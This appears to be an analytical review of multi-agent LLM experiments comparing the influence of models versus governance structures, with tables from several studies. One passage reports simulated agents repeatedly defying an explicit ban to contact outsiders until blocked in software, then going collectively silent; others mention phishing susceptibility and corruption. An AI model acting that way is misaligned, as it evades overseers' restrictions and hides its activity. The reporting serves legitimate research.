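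Some simple rule changes would probably have changed the towns' results greatly. If the software had blocked every punch, theft and act of arson, the crime count would have been zero in all five towns. A small daily allowance of energy might have kept the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents alive. Neither change would have made the agents better at running a town, and the GPT-5-mini agents might have spent the full fifteen days achieving very little. But the two most quoted results, the crimes and the extinctions, depend on design choices that every town shared. The launch post lists roles, verification and governance among the things the platform can vary, so the missing experiment, which would vary them, is feasible.

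Another weakness is that the detailed figures come from one representative run per town. They don't show how much the numbers varied between runs, so we can't tell from them whether a difference such as 18 lies against 12 is real. The researchers did run each configuration "several times" and found the same broad pattern each time, which is some reassurance that the Grok town's collapse wasn't a fluke. The paper makes no statistical claims about which model is better.

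*Emergence World* provides the best evidence for the model-first view, but it argues that the right unit for safety analysis is the agent population together with its environment and the feedback between them. It also makes a structural recommendation, which is to use software that makes misuse impossible. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this. In defining its measure of crime, it attributes a high count under identical rules to the model and not to the environment. That doesn't follow if the environment allowed the model's tendencies to have such large effects.

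Commentators have drawn stronger conclusions than the researchers did. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, presented the study as a ranking. Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026) concluded that each town's outcome closely matched the way its model was trained. A Substack post, also called *Emergence World*, concluded that models' personalities "trend toward destiny at long time horizons". It also claimed that voting rules and institutional design "mattered enormously", which the study couldn't have shown either.

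### Do better models need less structure?

A related argument is that structure will matter less as models improve, because much of it makes up for their weaknesses. Reviewers catch mistakes, and dividing a long job keeps each part short enough for one agent to handle. A better model makes fewer mistakes and can handle longer jobs, but the extra agents still take time and money. In the translation example, the review gate helped the weaker model three times as much as the stronger one.

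This argument is convincing for structure that corrects mistakes, but much less so for structure that deals with conflicting interests. In the shared-server example, a more capable agent would work out at least as quickly as a less capable one that it benefits from resending its requests.

Chupilkin's market experiment tested both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 was more efficient under all five trading rules. But its efficiency differed by 41 points between its best and worst rules, compared with 38 for GPT-5 mini, so the better model was no less sensitive to the rules. Part of the reason is that random pairing limited what bargaining could achieve. This is only one pair of models in one market, but it goes against the idea that better models generally need less structure.

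Emergence AI has since repeated its experiment with newer models. Journal du Net's interview *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) explains that the agents kept their roles from the first season, while the researchers added new models and unexpected shocks. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the town on Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day, much like its predecessor. The other seven towns all reached the halfway point, so the GPT-5.5 town outlasted the earlier one on GPT-5-mini. This fits the idea that a better model can cope with rules under which a weaker one failed.

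The towns found the shocks harder to cope with. Inc. Russia reports that the seven remaining towns all recognised a phishing attack and warned their members, but some agents kept interacting with the malicious content. Later, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo about a law that would shut down their world, and no town checked it before acting. Nitta told La Nación that the company had assumed more capable models would be safer, and that the gap between capability and safety was the biggest surprise. Someone who puts training first could reply that capability was not what mattered, and that these models needed better training in how to act on what they knew.

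The town on Claude Opus 4.8 is the hardest case for that reply, because the earlier Claude town had kept the law so well. According to Inc. Russia, its agents decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and four people answered. The agents kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions, and gave up only when the researchers blocked the means of contact in software. They then took a collective "vow of silence", and messages between them fell by about 81%.

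## The case that no structure is best for every model and task

A review gate is useful only if the agents can produce work that the reviewer will accept, and a vote catches mistakes only if some of the voters notice them. If most structures depend on the agents in this way, nobody can say which structure is best without knowing the model and the task. People who hold this view agree that structure has large effects, but they expect those effects to change, and sometimes reverse, from one model or task to the next.

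### An idea from the study of factories

The view comes from research on human organisations. Early management writers such as Frederick Taylor looked for principles that would make any organisation productive. *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* describes how scholars who doubted this "one best way" developed contingency theory, which holds that the right structure depends on the organisation's situation.

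Joan Woodward, a British sociologist, studied manufacturing firms in south-east Essex in the 1950s. Perrow (2010) reports in *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations* that she found different structures in firms with different technologies, and that the most successful firms had structures that suited their technology. Roughly, managers could keep control central when production was routine but had to spread decisions out when it was not.

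James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) describes a good match in more detail. Nickols (2019) lists its claims in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, and several concern how jobs depend on one another. In the publisher's translation group, for example, fifty translators who each handle an unrelated product label hardly need to talk, and a shared style guide will do. If a layout agent has to wait for the finished translation, the two need a schedule. But if several translators split a novel, each one's choice of names and tone affects what the others should write. They have to keep adjusting to one another, so Thompson would put them in one group with some freedom to run itself. He also expected fixed rules to work in a stable environment, but thought an unpredictable one would require local units that watch for changes and plan responses.

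The evidence for contingency theory in human organisations is mixed. *Structural Contingency Theory* reports that the early studies supported it. Later research on firms in the English Midlands mostly did not find that technology shaped a firm's whole structure. Technology seemed to mainly affect the jobs closest to the workflow, so it mattered more in small firms. Thompson's propositions came from reasoning rather than a dataset.

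Woodward and Thompson focused mainly on fitting the structure to the work. In an agent society, the structure also has to fit the model, because the builder can replace every worker at once by switching models.

### Seven governments and three models

Fei and colleagues tested this by turning seven historical governments into workflows for AI agents. The Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol governments became pipelines of four to six steps. Tang China and the United States became gated pipelines. In the Tang version, a planner drafts a proposal, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. The American version has five gates, and a rejection at any of them ends the task.

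The structure based on Edo Japan is an autonomous cluster of four agents working in parallel. The one based on Athens is a consensus system in which seven voters with different political leanings decide by majority.

The researchers ran every government, plus a single agent working alone, with three models: MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first benchmark, PinchBench, has 23 short office tasks such as drafting an email or summarising data. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1, with credit for partial success. These are the average scores as percentages:

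| | Pattern | MiniMax | Kimi | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Pipeline | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Pipeline | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Pipeline | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | Gated pipeline | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Gated pipeline | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Autonomous cluster | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
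| Athens | Consensus | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The Tang design was the best government for MiniMax, at 88.2%, so a builder who tested only that model would have chosen it, but it was the worst for Gemini, at 27.2%. The Mongol pipeline was by far the best for Kimi but second worst for Gemini.

Fei and colleagues report that the best and worst "institutions" differ by more than 57 points within a single model. MiniMax's gap of 57.1 points is between the Tang design and the single agent, which has no government. Among the seven governments, its gap is 45.2 points. The gaps for Kimi (58.6) and Gemini (60.5) are between two governments.

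### The reviewer that kept saying no

With Kimi, the Tang workflow often got stuck. The reviewer rejected the plan, the planner revised it, and the reviewer rejected it again, up to 15 times in a row. The software stops any task after 32 steps, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached that limit without an approval. Tasks took an average of 26.7 steps, compared with 5.9 for MiniMax under the same rules.

If a reviewer approves each version of a plan with probability q, independently of earlier attempts, the plan needs 1/q attempts on average. That's two attempts when q is 50% and fifty, far beyond the limit, when q is 2%. But the attempts don't look independent. The 18 stuck tasks account for 576 of the roughly 614 steps in the run, so the other five averaged fewer than eight steps each. Plans seem to have passed quickly or not at all, probably because the revisions didn't fix what the reviewer objected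 to.

This loop doesn't fully explain the low scores. The Gemini run that scored 27.2% averaged only 5.6 steps per task, so something else must have gone wrong there. Kimi scored almost the same without a reviewer, with 21.7% and 18 zeros as a single agent against 21.6% and 18 zeros in the Tang workflow. The loop certainly wasted effort, using about 89,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, while the single agent used about 4,000. But the reviewer may have been right to reject much of that work. Kimi's score was much lower than in the Mongol pipeline, where it scored 67.3%.

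Fei and colleagues suggest predicting such trouble from "gate density", the share of a workflow's stages that are gates. Their results don't fit this very well. The Tang workflow looped with only one gate in six stages. The American workflow has five gates in nine stages and never looped, because its rejections are final, but it scored poorly with all three models. What happens after a rejection seems to matter at least as much as the number of gates.

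A limit on rejections would stop the loop. The researchers' software can optionally force an approval after a set number of rejections, but this also lets through work the reviewer still considers bad.

### Smaller differences on harder tasks

The second benchmark, ClaweBench, has 104 tasks that require several steps and often several tools. On these tasks, the gap between the best and worst design shrank to 11.8 points for MiniMax, 8.2 for Kimi and 9.7 for Gemini. Kimi's figure again uses the single agent as the worst case. Fei and colleagues think that on tasks this difficult, the model's ability to plan matters more than how the agents divide the work.

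Kimi was also the weakest model on the short tasks and the strongest on the long, hard ones. Fei and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks test different abilities. They could be right, but it's odd that the best model on the long tasks scored zero on 18 of 23 short ones when it worked alone. A technical problem, such as trouble with the format of the tools, would also explain those zeros.

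Splitting the seven governments' scores in the same way as the invented translation table gives these shares of the variation:

| | Government | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Short tasks, without Kimi | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| Hard tasks | 5% | 94% | 1% |

The short tasks fit contingency theory well. At least a third of the variation depends on the particular pairing of government and model, whether or not Kimi is included, although some of that could be chance because the researchers ran each pairing only once. The hard tasks fit the model-first view much better. The effect of the pairing almost disappears there, so the same governments did relatively well with every model. The top government changes from Qin-Han with MiniMax and Gemini to the Soviet pipeline with Kimi, but Kimi's scores under those two governments are only half a point apart.

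The Qin-Han pipeline was the only government that beat the single agent with all three models on both benchmarks, with leads of 1.5 to 48.4 points. So a structure can help every model in an experiment even if no structure is best for every model, and a publisher that expects to switch models should care more about the consistent help. Each result comes from a single run, though, so a lead of 1.5 points could easily be luck.

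It's hard to say why Qin-Han did well, because the governments differ in their number of agents and in the prompts describing the agents' characters, as well as in their patterns. Qin-Han and Edo also have a monitor, an extra agent that watches the work and can issue warnings or force a decision. These two governments had the highest average scores on the short tasks, so the monitor might explain some of the success attributed to the pipeline and the cluster.

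### Who pays when the group fails

Yujiao Chen's threshold game varies much less at a time, only the clause about who drops out after a failure. The three agents always hold 12 units between them, which can be divided in 19 ways. With 12 possible thresholds, that makes 228 starting positions. Chen ran each one four to six times under each of the five rules with each of the seven models, 33,924 games in total.

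Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and must contribute a total of 10 within three rounds. They have enough for everyone to survive. Suppose also that the poorest agent drops out after a failed round. If nobody contributes in the first round, the agent with 1 unit drops out and forfeits it. The other two still have 11 units, so they can contribute the 10 and finish the game without the poorest agent.

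None of the three can prevent this alone. The poorest agent has only 1 unit to give. Neither of the other two can reach 10 on its own, and one that gave everything it had would become the poorest and drop out instead. So once each agent expects the others to give nothing, it has no reason to give anything.

The same failed round has different consequences under the other rules. If the richest agent drops out, the remaining two have 6 units and can't reach the threshold. If a random agent drops out, the group can still succeed only if it loses the poorest, a one-in-three chance. If nobody drops out until the end, the group still has all 12 units after the failed round.

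Protecting the poorest agent can therefore make a failure harder to recover from. Chen found that with GPT-4.1 mini, the survivors of a failed round could still cover the shortfall in 96% of games when the poorest agent had dropped out, but in only 33% when the richest had.

The table gives the average share of agents lost, as a percentage, for each pairing of model and rule:

| | All at the end | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
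|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing only the rule moved losses by between 22 points (GPT-4.1 nano) and 58 points (Claude Haiku 4.5). Across the table, the rule accounts for about 27% of the variation, the model for 38% and the interaction between the two for 34%. Each figure in the table is an average of almost a thousand games, so chance can't explain much of the interaction's share. In Chupilkin's market experiment, that share was larger, at 46%.

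The effect of voting varied widely by model. With voting, GPT-4.1 nano lost 8% of its agents and GPT-5.1 lost 76%. The GPT-5.1 agents treated the vote as their best means of survival and kept their units to bargain with, so first-round contributions averaged only 5% of the threshold. The loser of each vote took its remaining units out of the game, which made the next round harder.

### The effect of naming the loser

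Chen then used GPT-5.1 and 17 of the starting positions to examine why the agents let the poorest drop out. One version of the prompt included a sentence naming the poorest agent as the one that would bear the loss. The other omitted that sentence but kept the mechanics and payoffs the same. In single-round games, the poorest agent dropped out 81% of the time with the sentence and 22% without it. Without the sentence, first-round contributions rose from 29% to 129% of the threshold.

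This is hard to explain if rules work mainly through incentives. Pierucci and colleagues describe an institution as a change in the agents' payoffs, and by that description the two versions are the same rule. Yet GPT-5.1 behaved very differently under them because one sentence pointed to a victim.

The protection mostly disappeared in games with three rounds, where the poorest agent dropped out 65% of the time even without the name (and 87% with it). Chen attributes this to agents working out the hidden rule by watching who dropped out. In 43 of the 44 games Chen analysed, at least one agent did this in its written reasoning. But this can't fully explain the result, because Chen reports that most of the damage happened in the first round, before the agents had anything to learn from. A longer game also makes it less risky to wait and see whether others will pay.

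Hiding the name can also increase losses. When the rule removes the richest agent, naming that agent gives it a reason to pay before the round fails. In the three-round games, deleting the name raised losses under this rule by 29 points.

### Is there really no safe default?

Chen concludes that none of the five rules is a safe default across models and starting positions. That's true, but waiting until the end before anyone drops out did better on average than the other four rules. It lost an average of 9% of agents across the seven models, compared with 19% for random removal and at least 32% for each of the others. It also had the lowest losses for six of the seven models, and five models lost almost no agents under it. These results are a good reason to choose this rule when the model isn't known.

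The exception is serious, however. Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under the rule, and it was clearly the worst of the five in 89 of the 228 starting positions. Since agents lose nothing by holding back before the last round, these may have waited for each other until it was too late. Only GPT-5.1 also failed this way to any extent. These two were probably the most capable models in the experiment, so the rule's good record with smaller models might not reassure a publisher that plans to upgrade.

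A cautious publisher might care more about the worst case than the average. Random removal is about as good by that standard. Its highest loss for any model was 40%, and it was clearly the worst rule in at most five starting positions for any model.

The case against removing the poorest agent is more general. This rule was never clearly the safest for any of the seven models in any of the 228 starting positions, and the poorest agent dropped out in 30% to 87% of games. It wasn't always the worst rule, because four of the models lost more agents when the richest dropped out. But a builder can reasonably rule it out without knowing the model, even though the same evidence doesn't identify one rule that is always best.

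Chen advises testing a rule with the model and resources that will be used, and testing it again whenever the model, the prompt or the resources change. The numbers may not carry over to other settings, because the game has only three agents, which can't talk or form coalitions, and the standard prompt told them to survive and become the richest. When the prompt gave them a cooperative goal instead, GPT-5.1's poorest agent dropped out in 68% of three-round games, down from 87%.

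### What stays the same when the agents change

The simulated settlement that Marsden and colleagues built suggests that some effects of structure depend less on the model than others, so a builder may not have to retest everything after each upgrade. They changed the agents while keeping the system around them fixed, and then did the reverse, to find out which kinds of reliability came from the agents and which came from the system.

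When DeepSeek V4 Flash replaced the original agents, accepted actions in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429. The amount of work done and its cost clearly depended on the agents. But the ledger still kept a single history that no agent could alter, and it gave a reason for every refusal. The DeepSeek agents had no memory of their own, yet after a shutdown in the middle of a job, they resumed their duties using only information from the settlement.

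The guarantee against false reports of finished work is weaker than it sounds. All 2,581 reports from the DeepSeek agents were true, so they did not test whether the check catches false ones.

The agents also differed in how they responded to a refusal. In one experiment, another agent had already reserved a resource they needed. The original agents tried to use it 42, 41 and 39 times in three runs, because they weren't programmed to respond to refusals. The DeepSeek agents tried once, once and three times. So the ledger blocked both kinds of agent, but its refusals prevented wasted attempts only if the agent took them into account. Marsden and colleagues caution that the DeepSeek agents' slower pace might also explain the difference.

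Some of the agents' accuracy came from the system they worked in. The settlement had a tribunal that decided why parts of its mine had collapsed, and some of the collapses were sabotage. The researchers added a rule that recorded what each safety warning had replaced, so that the tribunal could tell a sudden warning from a long-standing one and look more closely for tool marks. With the same agents, across 107 verdicts on sabotaged parts of the mine, wrongful accusations fell from 44 to 4 and correct findings rose from 35 to 75.

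Other changes to the tribunal helped or hurt depending on the evidence, as contingency theory predicts. With no legible tool marks, a tribunal that consulted the agents' beliefs blamed innocent people in 60 of 102 verdicts, while one that ignored those beliefs blamed nobody and left all 102 cases unexplained. But when the researchers added eyewitnesses who truthfully reported the sabotage, consulting beliefs let the tribunal name the real culprit in 16 of 107 cases, and the eyewitness evidence never led it to name the wrong person.

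Marsden and colleagues ran all of the tribunal experiments with the original agents, so it's unclear whether the rule about warnings would have helped DeepSeek as much, or at all.

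## Whether the type of government has an effect of its own

Political science research on how human governments distribute decision-making power suggests two effects that might carry over to AI agents. The group's rules become harder to change when more agents have to agree. And when no single agent has much power, the model any one agent runs on matters less.

### How vetoes slow change

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares governments by their veto players, the people or bodies that have to agree before a policy can change. Britain usually has one, the governing party, while the United States has several (the president and both houses of Congress).

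Suppose the publisher's group pays translators at most $10 a page and is considering a new limit. A quality agent prefers $20, a scheduling agent $14 and a finance agent $6. Each will accept any limit closer to its preferred figure than $10 is.

| Who has to agree | Limits they would accept instead of $10 |
|---|---|
| Quality agent | Up to $30 (it would choose $20) |
| Quality and scheduling agents | Up to $18 |
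| Quality, scheduling and finance agents | None |

When all three agents have a veto, the finance agent blocks every increase and the other two block every cut. The limit can't change while it is between the lowest and highest figures the agents prefer, here $6 and $20. If it started at $40, all three would agree to lower it.

Tsebelis calls the set of changes that would get through the "winset". Adding a veto player either shrinks the winset or leaves it the same. For example, a fourth agent that wants $16 would accept anything up to $22, so if it joined only the quality and scheduling agents, the range would still end at $18. Reading notes at adambrown.info describe such a veto player as "absorbed" by the others. Vetoes slow change more when the players who hold them want different things, as Tsebelis also argued in his later book *Veto Players*. Agents that run on the same model may want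 much the same thing, so giving ten copies a veto each might slow change little more than giving one copy a veto.

Majority voting is much less restrictive. Two of the publisher's three agents want a higher limit, so they could outvote the finance agent and raise the limit to anything up to $18. Tsebelis shows that when three voters decide two issues at once, such as price and deadline, a majority can nearly always find something it prefers to the current policy.

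Vetoes protect bad policies as well as good ones. If a fraudulent contractor persuades the quality agent to ask for $20, the finance agent's veto saves the publisher money. But if market rates rise and no translator will work for $10, the same veto stops the orders. Tsebelis takes no side on whether policies should be hard to change, but he argues that governments or whole regimes that can't change their policies are more likely to fall. So a group with many vetoes could have very stable rules and still recover badly from a shock.

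The example also shows how vetoes could make the choice of model matter less. Suppose the publisher switches the quality agent to a model that would choose $6. If that agent decides alone, the limit falls from $20 to $6. With all three vetoes in place, it stays at $10 under either model. But this works only because the other two agents stayed the same. If the publisher switches all three at once and each would choose at least $20 with the new model, they will raise the limit because none of them will veto it.

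### When it matters who is in charge

If constraints on power make individuals matter less, a change of leader should affect a dictatorship more than a democracy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested this by comparing economic growth in the five years before and after each of 57 leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. They used these deaths because the timing had nothing to do with the economy. Other changes of leader can depend on growth, since voters, for instance, tend to re-elect a government in a boom.

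Some countries did better after the death and others did worse, so the average change was close to zero. But the variance of the changes, a measure of their spread, was 31% higher than these countries' normal ups and downs would produce. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better (a typical difference between leaders) adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

The effect came from the autocracies:

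| | Deaths | Variance of growth changes (normal = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 29 | 1.62 |
| Democracies | 22 | 1.00 |

Among the autocracies, there was strong evidence of an effect for the nine leaders who ruled without political parties, but no clear effect for the fifteen who ruled with them. Autocrats without a legislature also had a much larger effect than those with one.

Jones and Olken point out that constraints hold back good leaders as well as bad ones. Democratic institutions might have prevented the policies that ruined Mozambique under Samora Machel, but they might also have blocked Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China. If the same is true of agents, a government with strong checks would narrow the gap between models partly by making the best ones less useful.

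The result for democracies rests on only 22 leaders' deaths, so it could easily miss a modest effect. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect. This weakens the case that the type of government has an effect of its own. Both findings could still be right, because identifying which leaders mattered is harder than showing that leaders as a group did.

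Evidence from monarchs supports Jones and Olken. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) used the fact that European rulers inherited the throne regardless of ability, and that generations of inbreeding made their ability vary almost at random. Their sample covered 331 monarchs in 13 states between 990 and 1800, according to *Do Leaders Matter?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A ruler's ability mattered more where no parliament constrained them.

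### Three simulated governments

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested whether the type of government matters more than the model. They built three simulated governments in which each agent played an institution, such as the treasury or the parliament. Agents wrote what they wanted to do, and a program called the Game Master determined the outcomes.

The researchers ran these governments with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They concluded that governance structure influenced corruption more than the model did, except with models that failed almost regardless of the structure.

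The three governments have political names, but they are simplified templates. The appendix describes what differed between them:

| | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Executive | General Secretary, Politburo and Central Committee | Elected prime minister, president and cabinet | President, 15 departments and independent agencies |
| Oversight | National assembly and courts | Parliament, constitutional court and electoral commission | Congress, audit office and courts |
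| Economy | Central planning | Mixed, with a planning commission | Mixed, mostly market |

Since all of this changed at once, the experiment can't show which part made a difference. The socialist government might have done better because of its constitutional court, because it had no State Security ministry, or because its economy created fewer opportunities for bribes. For the same reason, the experiment isn't a clean test of vetoes. Some extra runs with GPT-5 mini left out the political labels and showed the same broad pattern of failures, so the names alone probably don't explain the results.

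### How one bad passage fails a whole run

The researchers cut the transcripts of 180 runs into 28,112 segments. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each segment for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm. A run counted as a "governance failure" if at least one segment passed the thresholds for severity and confidence.

A run had about 156 segments on average, so this is a strict standard. People checked the judge on 200 segments, deciding by majority whether each was corrupt. They agreed with 82% of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge flagged 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that their corruption rates are, if anything, slightly too low.

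That may be true for segments, but it doesn't follow for runs. If the judge wrongly flagged one honest segment in 200, and its mistakes were independent, about 54% of completely honest runs would count as failures. The false-alarm rate could be much lower, since a segment also had to pass the thresholds, but a sample of 200 is too small to rule this out. Longer transcripts also give the judge more chances to flag something, which could put the federal government, with its 28 agents, at a disadvantage.

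The safeguards were a short charter and two switches. The charter was a prompt stored in the agents' memory that read "No bribes. Disclose conflicts. Cite rules. No collusion." The switches were executable rules, with software blocking private messages and transfers of money. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru report that the safeguards reduced risk in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures. However, the table that would compare them marks every result as not run, so no figures support either claim.

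### Does the regime outweigh the model?

These are the percentages of runs with a governance failure, with the averages added:

| | Communist | Socialist | Federal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 43 |
| Qwen 0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen 2B | 100 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| Qwen 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
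| Average | 88 | 68 | 89 | 82 |

Across all six models, the average failure rate differs by about 21 percentage points between the best and worst regimes and by about 57 percentage points between the best and worst models. Failure rates therefore vary more by model than by regime, which is the opposite of the paper's main claim.

The researchers limit the claim to models that don't fail every time, which is reasonable because a model stuck at 100% can't show any effect of the regime. But the claim still depends heavily on which models are left out:

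| Models included | Gap between regimes | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 21 | 57 |
| All except Qwen 4B | 25 | 57 |
| All except Qwen 4B and 9B | 31 | 53 |
| Only GPT-5 mini and Claude | 58 | 21 |

Only the last row supports the claim. It includes just the two proprietary models, and the order reverses completely. A larger set of models tends to have a wider gap between its extremes, but adjusting for the number of models and regimes doesn't change the order in either the first row or the last.

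On severe corruption, the study's strictest measure, the model matters even more. The averages differ by 18 points between regimes and by 83 points between models. Fewer models score the maximum on this measure, so a ceiling effect is less able to explain the smaller difference between regimes.

The results give some good evidence that structure matters. With GPT-5 mini and Claude, the socialist government failed in 4 of 20 runs, while the other two governments failed in 28 of 40. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The socialist government was also best or tied for best with every model except Qwen 2B, where it had one more failure than the federal government.

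The choice of model mattered most under the socialist government, even though it was the best of the three structures. Failure rates under it ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model, a gap of 90 percentage points. The gap was 60 points under the communist government and only 25 under the federal one, where every model did badly. The evidence on human leaders would suggest a smaller gap under the socialist government, at least if its advantage came from stronger checks on power.

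### Small cells and a puzzle about size

The government with the highest failure rate also depended on the model. It was the federal government with Claude, at 80%, and the communist government with GPT-5 mini. Fei and colleagues similarly found that the best of their historical governments changed with the model.

Most cells have only ten runs, though. Claude failed in 8 of 10 runs under the federal government (95% confidence interval about 44% to 97%) and in 4 of 10 under the communist government (about 12% to 74%). If these two governments were equally bad for Claude, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in six. The gap between the federal and socialist governments is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Claude failed in only 1 of 10 runs under the socialist government, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

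Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru explain the Qwen results by capability, saying that larger Qwen models are more corrupt and that a sufficiently capable model under weak constraints can overwhelm the effect of governance. But Qwen 4B was the model that failed every run on all three of their measures. The larger Qwen 9B did better on severe corruption, with rates of 80% under the communist government and 50% under the socialist one.

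GPT-5 mini and Claude are a bigger problem for this explanation, because they failed least even though they are almost certainly more capable than any of the four Qwen models. Perhaps the small Qwen models were more easily confused about their roles, or wrote more stories about corruption because the setting suggested it. Their training to avoid misconduct may also have been weaker. The study can't separate these possibilities, but it gives little reason to think capability by itself makes agents corrupt.

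### A charter and a mediator

An earlier experiment, *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), varied fewer features of government and used a single model, DeepSeek-R1, for the political agents. It simulated a country with ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator run by GPT-4o. Each run lasted ten legislative sessions, with a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth.

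The agents had elaborate life stories full of trauma and hidden motives. One legislator's profile included the belief that "Power is the only currency that matters". The researchers then counted power-seeking as a sign of misalignment, so they were partly measuring how well the agents played their assigned characters.

The measure is called the Power-Preservation Index. A program searches speeches, bills and media reports for phrases that suggest actions such as suppressing the opposition or bypassing the legislature, and weights them by severity. The index measures what agents write, so an agent that learned to seek power in more polite language would get a better score.

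The design has three choices: the electoral system, the charter and the form of debate. Under the minimal charter, agents had a few weakly enforced rules. The other charter, modelled on Anthropic's Constitutional AI (a method of training a model on written principles), told them to protect minority participation and put public welfare first. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, who drafted compromises. Srinivasan and Patapati report three combinations, all under first-past-the-post elections:

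| | Minimal charter, free debate | Principled charter, free debate | Principled charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The first two columns differ only in the charter, and the last two only in the form of debate, so the results partly separate the two effects. Introducing the charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again.

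The published results don't include a mediator with the minimal charter. If the mediator always removes 0.47 points, the index would be 1.38. If it always halves the index, it would be about 0.9, as good as the charter on its own. If the mediator works only by appealing to the charter's principles, as it did in the published transcript, it might not help at all. The results can't distinguish these cases, so they don't show whether a group could use a mediator instead of the charter.

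There is also some doubt about which runs had which charter. The researchers present one transcript as an example of the principled charter with a mediator, but its file name says "minimal_charter". The file name may be a mistake. If it is right, though, the researchers did run the missing combination, and the transcript shows a successful compromise without the principled charter.

The charter was also enforced by software. It required public votes and a supermajority for changes to procedure, and the simulation could veto actions that broke the charter's principles. Under the minimal charter, the software imitated a filibuster by sometimes making a bill fail despite majority support. A setting controlled how much the mediator dampened extreme positions. So the differences in policies enacted and in polarisation came partly from the researchers' programming, not only from the agents' behaviour.

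It's unclear how many runs the table is based on. Srinivasan and Patapati report averages and standard deviations over "multiple" runs, but their configuration file specifies one run for each combination of three electoral systems, two charters and two forms of debate, which would make twelve runs. With one run per combination there would be no standard deviation to report, so they must have done more runs or pooled results in a way they don't describe.

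The table covers only one electoral system, so we can't tell from it whether proportional representation would have done better. The experiment also can't show that the charter or mediator would work with another model, because one model played all the politicians.

### Appointing or electing the agent in charge

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) varied the type of governance more simply, by keeping the group's task the same and changing only how the group got a leader. They tested six models in a game of shared contributions. Five agents each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it gave. A manager could reward agents or punish them for giving too little.

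Some groups had a permanent manager, some elected one every five rounds, and others rotated the job each round. Averaged over the models, cooperation was highest with a permanent manager, lower with an elected one and lowest with a rotating one. Any contribution counted as full cooperation, even a single token.

Having a manager appeared to narrow the gap between models. Without one, Claude groups cooperated 100% of the time, Grok groups 16% and Qwen groups 0%. With a manager, Grok groups reached 100% and Qwen groups between 56% and 76%. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to the manager's power to enforce contributions.

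But agents in the groups with a manager could also talk to one another, while agents in the comparison groups couldn't. In a separate experiment with no managers, communication alone raised cooperation from 4.5% to 95% in Grok groups, and Qwen groups reached 62% with both public and private messages. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting the agents talk.

Each set-up ran only five times, which is another reason for caution. Gemini groups with no manager and no communication cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although the conditions appear to be the same. Given that gap, the ranking of permanent, elected and rotating managers might change if the experiments were repeated.

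*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found elections more useful. Its agents harvested a shared resource that partly regrew after each cycle, and the simulation ended if too little was left. The study compared groups with no leader, with a fixed leader and with elections in every cycle. Candidates proposed harvest plans, and the winner's plan guided the group, although each agent still decided privately how much to take.

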